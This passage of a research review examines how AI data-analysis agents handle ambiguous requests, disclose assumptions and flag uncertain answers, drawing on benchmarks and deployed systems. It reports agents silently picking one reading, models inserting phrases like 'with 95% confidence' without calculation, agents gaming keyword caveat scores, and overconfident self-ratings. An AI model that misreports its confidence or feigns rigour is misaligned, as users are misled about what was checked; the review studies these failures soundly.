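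The second gain came from a formatting fix, not better judgement. In 22 of 147 runs without the procedure, Haiku wrapped an otherwise acceptable answer in an extra layer of formatting, and the harness rejected it. The new harness removed that layer.

Self-critique added little, probably because the verifying model was given the answer and the format check but did not test anything against the data. In some runs that got worse, the plan included a constraint, the agent did not follow it, and the verifier did not catch the error. Chen and Arifuzzaman suggest giving the verifier small programs that check the finished files.

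### Did Haiku judge the data better?

It is uncertain how much of the gain in score came from planning and how much from formatting repairs. Chen and Arifuzzaman could re-score only about 30% of the runs that failed because of the extra layer, and half of those recovered. Depending on what happened in the rest, formatting repairs account for 14% to 71% of the gain. If the figure is 71%, everything else in the procedure added only about 0.05 to the score.

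The same fault may have affected the caveat rate, which they could not recalculate. Suppose, as an extreme case, that 15% of the compared runs had the extra layer and the scorer found no caveats in any of them. Haiku's rate in its other runs would then have been 0.738 ÷ 0.85, or about 87%, and the real improvement only about three percentage points. The true effect is probably between 3 and 16 points.

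Keyword scoring is another reason for doubt, because an agent can mention partial coverage without having checked for it. The planning and verification prompts share some vocabulary with a minority of the task families. Without the affected tasks, the gain was still between 12.5 and 16.5 points, so Haiku was not simply repeating words from the prompts. But Chen and Arifuzzaman report no comparison of the keyword scores with human readers' judgement. They also describe a run in which another model, GPT-4o mini, repeated terms from the documentation in its explanation but did not follow the policy in its code.

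The test does not measure false alarms either. Every family contains a real hazard, so an agent that attached the same long list of warnings to every file could get a perfect caveat rate. Passing also requires correct data, which limits how much empty warnings could raise the pass rate. A fairer test would include a clean copy of each file and deduct points for needless warnings about it.

The benefit may also require a fairly capable model. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, both weaker than Haiku, gained nothing from the procedure. GPT-4o mini filled its context window before it could submit a clean answer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite strayed off task even with a plan.

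Most importantly, an agent can find these hazards by inspecting the files. In a sales file, an agent following the procedure might find that March is missing or that one region reports in euros. But having both a gross and a net column is not a defect, so an agent could check the data thoroughly without wondering which one the user wants.

### Writing down what the data contain

An agent can also state its assumptions before it starts the analysis, when someone can still correct them. In *Walk Before You Run* (2026), Yuan, Ranka and colleagues tested written descriptions of the data that list the tables in a workbook, what each column means, how the tables connect and possible quality problems. They gave three models questions about messy Excel workbooks under three conditions: with the files alone, with a description the model had written itself, and with a correct one from the researchers.

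Accuracy generally rose with better descriptions. Two of the harder tasks show this pattern and an exception to it: finding linked errors in a financial spreadsheet, and working out where vehicles should go when a depot is full.

| Task and model | Files alone | Model's own description | Correct description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial spreadsheet, GPT-5.4 | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Depots, Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
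| Depots, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

Gemini did better with its own description than with the correct one, because it sent some vehicles to the wrong depot when using the correct one. Yuan and colleagues suggest that writing the description may have made Gemini examine the workbook more closely. These differences amount to only a few questions, so they can't show which kind of description works better in general.

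They propose that an expert who knows the data but doesn't write code could correct the description before the analysis begins. The condition with a correct description suggests how much that could help, but the experiment involved no people. In the revenue example, the description might include the line "Growth will use gross revenue, before returns and discounts." A finance manager could correct that by changing one word, and the agent would not have to wait if nobody objected.

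### Can a prompt make an agent more careful?

Telling a model to report uncertainty may change its wording more than its statistics. In *I Prompted 5 Frontier LLMs to “Report Uncertainty”*, Patibandla describes a small experiment with RealDataAgentBench, a set of 23 data-science tasks that Patibandla built and introduced in *I Built a Benchmark That Proves Most LLM Agents Are Statistically Blind*. The benchmark scores the statistical validity of an analysis separately from whether the final number is correct. In one task, an overall relationship in sales data reverses once the analyst accounts for a third variable, and most agents confidently report the overall relationship.

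Five models attempted five of the hardest tasks on statistical inference. Their average validity score was 0.28 with an ordinary prompt, 0.31 with a request for confidence intervals and p-values, and 0.47 with guidelines and an instruction to act as a careful statistician.

Patibandla concludes that the models became better at sounding like statisticians, not at statistical reasoning, and reports that they often added phrases such as "with 95% confidence" without a proper calculation. This conclusion fits the second prompt, which barely raised the score, better than the third, which raised it to 0.47. Patibandla also claims that the scorer checks for real evidence, such as correctly calculated intervals, and not just keywords. If so, the third prompt's higher score reflects at least some better statistics. If the scorer does reward wording, the scores can't separate good statistics from imitation.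 The account is a blog post that gives only averages, so it is weak evidence either way.

Better-documented tests support the concern behind it. *Fisher-R1* introduces 425 hypothesis-testing tasks from economics, biology and medicine, on which agents often reached wrong conclusions from analyses that ran correctly. *StatABench* (2026) had a language model grade reports from two agents. The two agents' reports averaged 91 and 69 for practical relevance, but only 56.5 and 39.5 for grounding in the data. Human raters gave similar averages. A report can therefore have suitable sections and sensible advice but be based on a poor reading of the data.

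A prompt can still change what the agent tells the user. In *Making a Coding Agent Say No*, on his blog Marginally Interesting, Mikio Braun gave a simple agent nine days of invented sales data and asked for a projection for the year ahead, for investors. When the prompt described the agent as an expert programmer, it projected about 131,000 dollars. Braun then described it as a data scientist who owned the analysis and should push back on unsound requests. This time the agent said it could not responsibly give a projection and listed the data it would need. It also offered a rough figure of 109,000 dollars, on the stated assumption that nothing would change. With that assumption stated, the reader can see that the figure is just the average daily sales of 299.50 dollars multiplied by 365. Braun doubts that anyone would want this much scepticism about every request.

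### One answer for each reading

When a question has several readings, the agent can answer all of them. In *AMBROSIA*, Saparina and Lapata (2024) asked models to do this with database questions. For example, in a request to show screenwriters and editors on work-for-hire contracts, the contract condition could apply to both groups or only to the editors. The best model, Llama 3 70B, produced 31% of the correct queries for ambiguous questions, compared with 66% for unambiguous ones.

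Newer models write much better queries but still tend to give only one reading of a request. In *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, Xu, Lin and Ma (2026) tested four of them on choices about how to calculate a number, which is closer to the revenue question. One request was for the average rental price per day of a set of films. Suppose two films each cost 6 dollars to rent, one for two days and the other for six. The average of their daily prices is (3 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2 dollars, but the average price divided by the average rental period is 6 ÷ 4 = 1.50 dollars.

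For each choice, the researchers wrote three versions of a request that differed only in whether they specified the first reading, specified the second, or left the choice open. Comparing the responses shows whether a model that omits a reading can't calculate it or just doesn't report it. The prompt told the models to state any important assumption the request left open and to provide queries for other supported readings.

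The models answered 80% to 98% of the specific requests correctly. On the open requests, they mentioned the choice in 38% to 70% of the 204 sets. Among the sets where a model could calculate both readings, Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned both in 58%, GPT-6 Sol in 48%, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 31% and GPT-6 Luna in 15%. So models often fail to disclose their assumptions even when directly told to. Still, the agents in the earlier prediction test, which had no such instruction, hardly ever offered their assumptions for correction.

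The hardest choices to report were those that no word in the request referred to. For instance, a request for the top ten customers doesn't specify what to do if the tenth and eleventh are tied. Sonnet gave both readings in only one of 22 sets about ties.

When a request had already settled the choice, each model wrongly said the choice was open in at most one of 204 answers. The models also offered alternatives on some other point in 4 to 20 of the 204. The low rate of false alarms is encouraging, and DiscRun-Bench doesn't check for them. But these requests spelled out every step of the calculation, which few users do.

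### Deciding before answering

Xu and colleagues got better results by having the model identify the possible readings of a request in a separate step before writing queries. In their method, Decide-Then-Answer, the model first writes out each reading as a complete request. If it finds only one, it answers as usual. Otherwise it takes up to four readings, writes a query for each in a separate call, runs all the queries and removes duplicate results. The user sees one answer with the others as alternatives.

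This method resembles the earlier one in *Disambiguate First, Parse Later* (2025), which also lists interpretations of a request, looks for missing ones and then writes a query for each. The newer method adds an explicit exception for clear requests. The table compares the methods on 111 of the request sets. Precision is the share of returned queries that were correct when the request was specific.

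| Method | Sonnet 5.5: both readings | Sonnet 5.5: precision | GPT-6 Sol: both readings | GPT-6 Sol: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 0% | 98% | 0% | 83% |
| One prompt asking for all readings | 58% | 95% | 42% | 83% |
| Disambiguate first | 9% | 19% | 32% | 67% |
| Decide-Then-Answer | 70% | 96% | 56% | 94% |

The older method did badly here because its shortened versions of the request often dropped other requirements. On new questions from *AMBROSIA*, Decide-Then-Answer returned every reading for only 36% of ambiguous questions with Sonnet and 41% with GPT-6 Sol, so users can't assume its list of alternatives is complete.

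A direct comparison of this method with asking used a simulated user who had one reading in mind and needed a second turn if the first response did not contain the right answer. On *AMBROSIA*, with one question in five ambiguous, Decide-Then-Answer needed 35 fewer user turns per 100 requests than a system that asked a clarifying question, and about nine more requests per 100 ended with the right answer. When the first response already contains the right answer, there is no second attempt in which the system could make a mistake.

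This comparison favours showing several answers, because the simulated user always recognised the one it wanted and read the others without effort. A real user might take the first figure and stop reading. The system that asked for clarification was also reconstructed from the documentation of commercial products. It asked whenever the first step of Decide-Then-Answer found an open choice, whether or not the request was ambiguous.

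After a user has chosen a reading, many systems rewrite the whole request to include that choice. Xu and colleagues found that keeping the original request and adding the choice as one clause gave the right result 81% of the time, and that rewriting lowered this by 8.5 to 10.5 percentage points. The rewritten requests usually kept the user's choice but lost something else, such as a formula or a column. This finding also applies to clarifying questions, so after the reply "net", an agent would do better to keep the question about growth as it was and add "use net revenue".

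Accepting more than one reading of a question also changes how overconfident a model appears. Xu and colleagues checked 79 questions from BIRD, a standard database benchmark, that had two valid readings with different answers. The four models were right 25% of the time by the official answer key and 57% when either reading counted. If a model stated 95% confidence, accepting either reading would shrink its calibration gap from 70 points to 38. The remaining gap is still large, but nearly half of the original would have been due to the key accepting only one reading.

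### When disclosure can replace a question

For the revenue question, the agent would help the user most by giving both growth figures, 20% for gross revenue and 3.3% for net. If it added only "assuming you mean gross revenue", the user would know which measure it chose but would have to ask again to learn that the choice matters.

Giving both figures also makes it easier for the agent to state its confidence honestly. If half the users mean net, the agent should be no more than 50% confident in an unlabeled "20%". If it labels both figures, it can be 99% confident that each is correct under its label. The agent still doesn't know which figure the user meant, but its answer no longer depends on guessing. This works only if the user meant one of the figures given.

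Whether to disclose or ask depends on how often the reader makes use of the disclosure. The ask-or-proceed rule extends to this comparison. Let *d* be the cost of reading the extra line, and *s* the chance that a user who needs the other figure notices it and uses it. With *p*, *r*, *L* and *c* as before, disclosure has a lower expected cost than asking when

*d* + *p*(1 − *s*)*L* < *c* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L*

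With the earlier figures, users lose an average of 9 minutes if the agent asks and 40 if it proceeds without saying anything. If the extra line takes half a minute to read, disclosure takes less time than asking only if *s* is above about 79%, and real readers may or may not pay that much attention. If *p* is only 0.02, disclosure takes less time than asking even if nobody reads the line carefully, and less than saying nothing if at least a quarter of the users who need the other figure notice the line.

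An agent can state its assumptions instead of asking a question when the request has only a few possible interpretations, the agent can calculate the answer for each with little computation, and someone will read the answer before acting on it. This also suits users better if they can't answer "gross or net?" in advance but would recognise the figure in last year's report.

Listing the possible answers works less well as the number of open choices grows. Four choices with two options each give 16 possible answers, too many to list. The agent can drop the choices that hardly change the result, but if several still matter, one or two questions are easier for the user than a long table. Some choices don't have a short list of options. A "low" film budget could be one below any number of thresholds, so the agent would have to ask for a threshold, or pick one and show how the result changes at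 nearby values.

Disclosure also can't replace a question when the output has room for only one answer. If the agent produces a file of predictions, or a figure that feeds straight into a payment system, the next program will use the values without processing a note about gross revenue. The agent should therefore settle the choice first if an error would have serious consequences.

Like a question, disclosure also depends on the agent noticing that there is a choice.

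## Do warnings on uncertain answers help readers catch errors?

An agent can flag an answer as uncertain without identifying what is unclear, as long as it has a score that tends to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. In tests on database questions, filtering answers by such scores caught many errors but also rejected many correct answers. One system cut its error rate from 55% to 24%, but only by leaving 73% of the questions unanswered. How readers respond to warnings on data analyses is less clear, because most of the relevant experiments studied other kinds of AI advice.

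### Choosing a threshold

The developer sets a threshold, and the software attaches a warning to every answer that scores below it. Suppose an agent answers 100 questions and gets 70 right, with these scores:

| Score | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or higher | 42 | 4 |
| 0.5 to 0.79 | 20 | 8 |
| Below 0.5 | 8 | 18 |

The developer could flag everything below 0.5 or everything below 0.8.

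| Threshold | Answers flagged | Errors flagged | Correct answers flagged | Error rate among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flag | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 26 | 18 | 8 | 16% (12 of 74) |
| 0.8 | 54 | 26 | 28 | 9% (4 of 46) |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 catches eight more errors but also flags 20 more correct answers. The share of flagged answers that are wrong falls from 69% to 48%, so each warning is weaker evidence of an error.

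A system can also withhold the answers it would otherwise flag. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that withholding answers at random lowers the hallucination rate without improving any decision. In the example, withholding 54 answers at random would cut the wrong answers that reach the reader from 30 to about 14, but 30% of the remaining answers would still be wrong. Using the score to choose the 54 lowers that share to 9%. A fair comparison between two methods therefore requires both to answer the same share of questions.

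The best threshold depends on how long it takes to check an answer. If a check costs *k* and always finds the error, and a wrong answer costs *L*, a warning is worthwhile when

chance that the answer is wrong × *L* > *k*

Suppose again that a wrong answer wastes 100 minutes. In the middle group of scores, 8 of 28 answers are wrong, so checking one saves an average of 29 minutes. If a check takes 10 minutes, the developer should flag that group by setting the threshold at 0.8. If a check takes 30 minutes, it takes longer than it saves, and a threshold of 0.5 is better.

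### Scores that make poor flags

If an agent gives nearly every answer a confidence score of 98%, the developer can't set a useful threshold for warnings. Suppose 30 of its 100 answers are wrong, and it gives 97 answers a score of 98% and the other three a score of 90%. A threshold of 99% flags every answer, while a threshold of 95% flags only the three. Even if all three are wrong, 27 of the 97 unflagged answers are wrong too, an error rate of 28% compared with 30% overall.

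Stated confidence behaved almost exactly like this in Richardson's (2026) *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, which tested how well AI turns ordinary questions into database queries. GPT-4o mini reviewed its queries for 800 questions, revised them where it saw a need, and stated its confidence in each. It stated at least 90% confidence in 99% of the queries, but only 47% of all the queries were right. Flagging every query with stated confidence below 90% would have marked about eight queries, when about 425 were wrong.

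Agreement between repeated runs spreads the scores out more, but it misses any error that every run makes. It can also hide an error that most runs make. In the clinical study, for example, seven of nine runs left out 184 eyes.

Richardson had GPT-4o mini write eight queries for each of 800 questions from the BIRD benchmark and took the most common query as the answer. An answer counted as correct if it returned the same result as a query written by a person, and 45% did. Richardson then compared signals for telling correct answers from wrong ones by their AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The share of identical queries scored 0.675, agreement among the queries' results scored 0.613, and whether the query ran and returned any rows scored 0.50.

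Agreement was least informative on the simpler queries, because the model's attempts often agreed on a wrong answer. Voss got much better results from agreement, but with models that read the tables as text. Mistakes in reading cells probably vary between attempts, whereas a model that misunderstands a database is likely to do so every time.

### A second model as checker

Richardson got a better signal by showing a separate model the question, a description of the database and the finished query, and asking whether the query was correct. That model did not run the query or see its result.

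| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Share of identical queries | 0.675 |
| GPT-4o mini as checker | 0.724 |
| GPT-4o as checker | 0.770 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as checker | 0.776 |
| GPT-4o and Claude combined | 0.822 |

A checker can detect that a query divides by the wrong total, even if all eight runs made the same mistake. GPT-4o had a large advantage over agreement on questions that needed arithmetic, such as ratios and percentages, with an AUROC of 0.813 compared with 0.716. Only 28% of the answers to these questions were right. On queries that grouped rows, GPT-4o did slightly worse than agreement. Combining the two best checkers helped because they made different mistakes. After Richardson adjusted the combined score using questions with known answers, its expected calibration error was 0.03, low enough that a developer could use the score as a probability in the rule above.

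Richardson then set a limit on the error rate, chose the threshold on half the questions, and tested it on the other half. The last column is a rough calculation from the other figures.

| Limit on errors | Questions left unanswered | Error rate among the rest | Correct answers withheld, per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 55% | 0 |
| 40% | 42% | 38% | 9 |
| 30% | 73% | 24% | 25 |
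| 20% | 91% | 14% | 37 |

At the 30% limit, the system withheld more than half of its correct answers. No threshold for agreement between runs met even the 40% limit. A stricter method, which guarantees the limit with 90% confidence, worked only for the 40% limit and left 84% of the questions unanswered.

A company that keeps records of past questions and their correct answers can train a small classifier as a cheaper checker. Richardson trained one on examples from the same databases, and at the 20% limit the system answered 21% of the questions with it, compared with 9% with GPT-4o as checker. But the classifier's AUROC fell from 0.768 to 0.661 on databases it had not seen, so it would need new training data whenever the company added an unfamiliar database.

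Warnings will not necessarily improve as agents do. When GPT-4.1 mini wrote the queries, it was right more often (52%), but GPT-4o mini was worse at finding its errors, with an AUROC of 0.677. Richardson attributes this to stronger models making subtler mistakes, and concludes that the checker should be at least as capable as the model it checks.

A checker also has limited ability to notice when an agent has chosen one reading of an ambiguous question without saying so. A query that calculates growth from gross revenue does answer "What was revenue growth?", so a careful checker may well approve it. Written definitions can help. BIRD supplies short notes with its questions on what certain terms mean, and adding them raised one checker's AUROC from 0.688 to 0.724. Some of the answers counted as errors may also have been reasonable readings that the answer key did not accept, as Xu, Lin and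 Ma found for other BIRD questions.

Richardson is the only author of this preprint, and the models that wrote the queries are now old. The starting error rate was also very high, so a developer with a more accurate agent could meet the same limits while withholding far fewer answers.

### Catching nearly every error

An earlier experiment started with more accurate systems, but its method of catching errors still had a serious drawback. In *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*, Somov and Tutubalina (2025) calculated one uncertainty score per query from the probabilities that the model assigned to the query's words. They fitted two overlapping bell curves to the scores, one for correct queries and one for errors, and rejected a query if its score fit the error curve better.

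| System and questions | Error rate before | Errors caught | Error rate among the rest | Questions left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 system, unfamiliar databases | 24% | 98% | 1–2% | 55–81% |
| T5-3B, hospital records | 29% | 92% | 3–4% | 29–35% |

The last two columns are calculated from the paper's figures, and they show ranges because the paper defines "false discovery rate" in two ways. Its own calculation uses the share of all questions on which the system rejected a correct query. By that definition, the GPT-4 system would have delivered correct answers to 18.8% of the questions, down from 76.5%. Elsewhere, the paper defines the rate as the share of rejected queries that were correct, which would leave correct answers to about 45%. Even on this more favourable reading, the system rejected about two correct queries for every three correct ones it kept.

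The smaller T5-3B model did better on hospital records partly because that test includes questions the database cannot answer. Somov and Tutubalina found that uncertainty scores were better for detecting these questions than for detecting faulty queries on answerable ones. A warning may therefore work well when someone asks for data the company doesn't have, but less well when the data is there and the agent miscalculates.

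A system can also act on its uncertainty before it finishes the query. *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention* (2025) describes one that stops when it becomes unsure which table to use, lists the tables in doubt, and then tries to correct itself or asks a person. Someone who knows the data can choose between two named tables much faster than they can check a finished answer marked "low confidence".

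### What readers do with a warning

A warning prevents an error only if someone acts on it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarises controlled studies in which wording that expressed uncertainty changed how much people relied on a language model's answers. But a warning is useful only if readers rely less on the wrong answers without rejecting too many of the right ones. A general drop in reliance could lead them to reject too many right answers along with the wrong ones.

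According to the same summary, explanations can make people rely more on AI advice without improving their decisions. Access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but citations can raise trust even when they only weakly support the answer. A long explanation of the method might therefore weaken the effect of a warning placed next to it, though the studies cited in the summary do not test that combination on data analyses.

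People also judge confidence for themselves, and their judgements can fail in the same way as an automatic score. In the think-aloud part of *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants answered factual questions with ChatGPT's help, and one trusted it less because its answers to simple questions were inconsistent. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), five people saw repeated responses to the question of whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn. One said that if the main answer was always the same, they wouldn't even check it on Google. Another took the repetition to mean that the model was drawing on a reliable source.

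These comments come from a few people, so they don't show how common the reaction is, but they suggest a risk in displaying agreement to users.

A reader who takes a warning seriously still has to find the error. *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023) observed analysts recruited from a large software company as they checked AI-generated analyses. It distinguished noticing a possible problem from confirming that the analysis was wrong. It also distinguished analysts who worked mainly from the data from those who worked mainly from the procedure the AI had used.

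A warning that only marks an answer as uncertain can help readers notice a possible error, but not confirm it. The material they need to confirm it depends on the error. A table of row counts would show that March is missing from a sales file, but the missing 184 eyes would be very hard to find without reading the code, where the strict inequality is visible. A user who can't program could see the warning and still have no way to act on it, unless it also includes what to check.

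### Ignored warnings and needless distrust

Frequent warnings may catch fewer errors than rare ones if readers start to ignore them. In the example of 100 answers, the 0.5 threshold flags 26 answers, and a reader who checks them all finds 18 errors. The 0.8 threshold flags 54 answers, of which 26 are wrong, but a reader who checks a random half of them would find only about 13 errors. The higher threshold catches more errors only if the reader checks at least 70% of its warnings.

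Readers can also overreact to warnings. A manager who has no time to check flagged answers and discards them all loses 8 correct answers at the 0.5 threshold and 28 at the 0.8 threshold, which is 40% of the correct answers.

Readers may be less careful with an answer that has no warning. Suppose a reader normally checks 30 of the 100 answers at random and so finds about 9 of the 30 errors. If the 0.5 flag leads them to check only the 26 flagged answers, they find 18 errors with slightly less work. But the near-constant score flagged only three answers, so a reader who checked only those would find at most three errors, fewer than by checking at random.

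In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people checked recommendations less carefully after answering clarifying questions, which is some reason to take this risk seriously. Flagging an answer is different from asking a clarifying question, so the effect may not carry over.

A company could make people think before they accept an answer, for instance by asking them to estimate the figure first. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* reports that such "cognitive forcing" may curb overreliance but takes more effort, so the company could reserve it for flagged answers that lead to an important decision. The studies described here did not measure how many errors people caught in flagged data analyses, so these calculations illustrate possible outcomes without estimating how often they occur.

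### What deployed agents do

Three data agents already in use rely more on verified queries, restating the question and showing their work than on warning readers that an answer is probably wrong.

According to the data company Databricks, its Genie agent labels an answer "Trusted" when it uses a SQL query that an expert at the customer's company has verified and stored. The expert's check is more reliable than a model's rating of its own confidence, but it covers only the calculation, not whether the query matches what the user meant. For example, a user who wanted growth in net revenue could get a "Trusted" answer based on a verified query for gross revenue.

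Genie also has an optional preview feature called Inspect. According to Databricks' *Genie Agents concepts*, Inspect reviews the query and writes smaller queries to test details such as filters and date ranges. If it finds a problem, it writes an improved query and returns whichever version answers the question better. Unlike Richardson's checkers, Inspect tests the query against the data. But it repairs the answer instead of warning the reader, so someone who sees the result may not learn there was any doubt. Users can separately ask for a person to review an answer.

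Databricks advertises "clarification over guessing" as one of Genie's safeguards, but the documentation says only that Genie can ask a follow-up question if it can't generate an answer. That would not cover the revenue question, because Genie could easily generate an answer from either column.

Snowflake, a data company, built Cortex Analyst to reject ambiguous questions and suggest similar ones that it can answer with confidence. Snowflake (2024) gives the example "What was the best product last year?", which is ambiguous if the company has several measures of "best". Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst REST API*, which describes the interface for programmers, says the reply to such a question contains suggestions and no query. Its example reply to an accepted question begins with "We interpreted your question as", which gives the user a chance to spot a misreading.

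The interface also returns a field called "confidence", which developers could easily mistake for a probability. Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst Verified Query Repository* says that the field shows which verified query the system used, so it has no score that developers could set a threshold on.

Snowflake (2024) reports that Cortex Analyst had over 90% accuracy on 150 of the company's own business questions, compared with 51% for GPT-4o with a single prompt. One question was which region sold most on Christmas Day, with no year given. Cortex Analyst used the most recent Christmas and showed this in its restated question, while GPT-4o used the Christmas before that. The test compares complete systems, so it doesn't show how much the rejections or restated questions contributed. Snowflake also ran the test itself, more than two years ago.

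*Inside OpenAI’s in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an agent built for OpenAI's data platform, which has more than 3,500 internal users and 70,000 datasets. The agent asks a clarifying question when a request is unclear and uses a default if nobody replies. If a question about business growth gives no dates, for example, it may assume the last seven or 30 days. Each answer comes with a summary of the assumptions and steps, and links to the query results.

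Emma Tang, who leads the team, told the news site VentureBeat that overconfidence was "a really big problem". The agent would decide it had found the right table and start the analysis straight away. Her team changed the prompt to make the agent compare more tables first, and she says the results improved. The agent also rates its own work at the end of every task, and Tang thinks it does this fairly well.

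OpenAI has published no figures for either claim. The self-rating is more doubtful, because GPT-4o mini's stated confidence varied so little in Richardson's test. GPT-5.2, which runs OpenAI's agent, is a much newer model and may rate its own answers more accurately. OpenAI's engineers already test the agent on questions for which they have written the correct queries, so they could check this by comparing its self-ratings on right and wrong answers.
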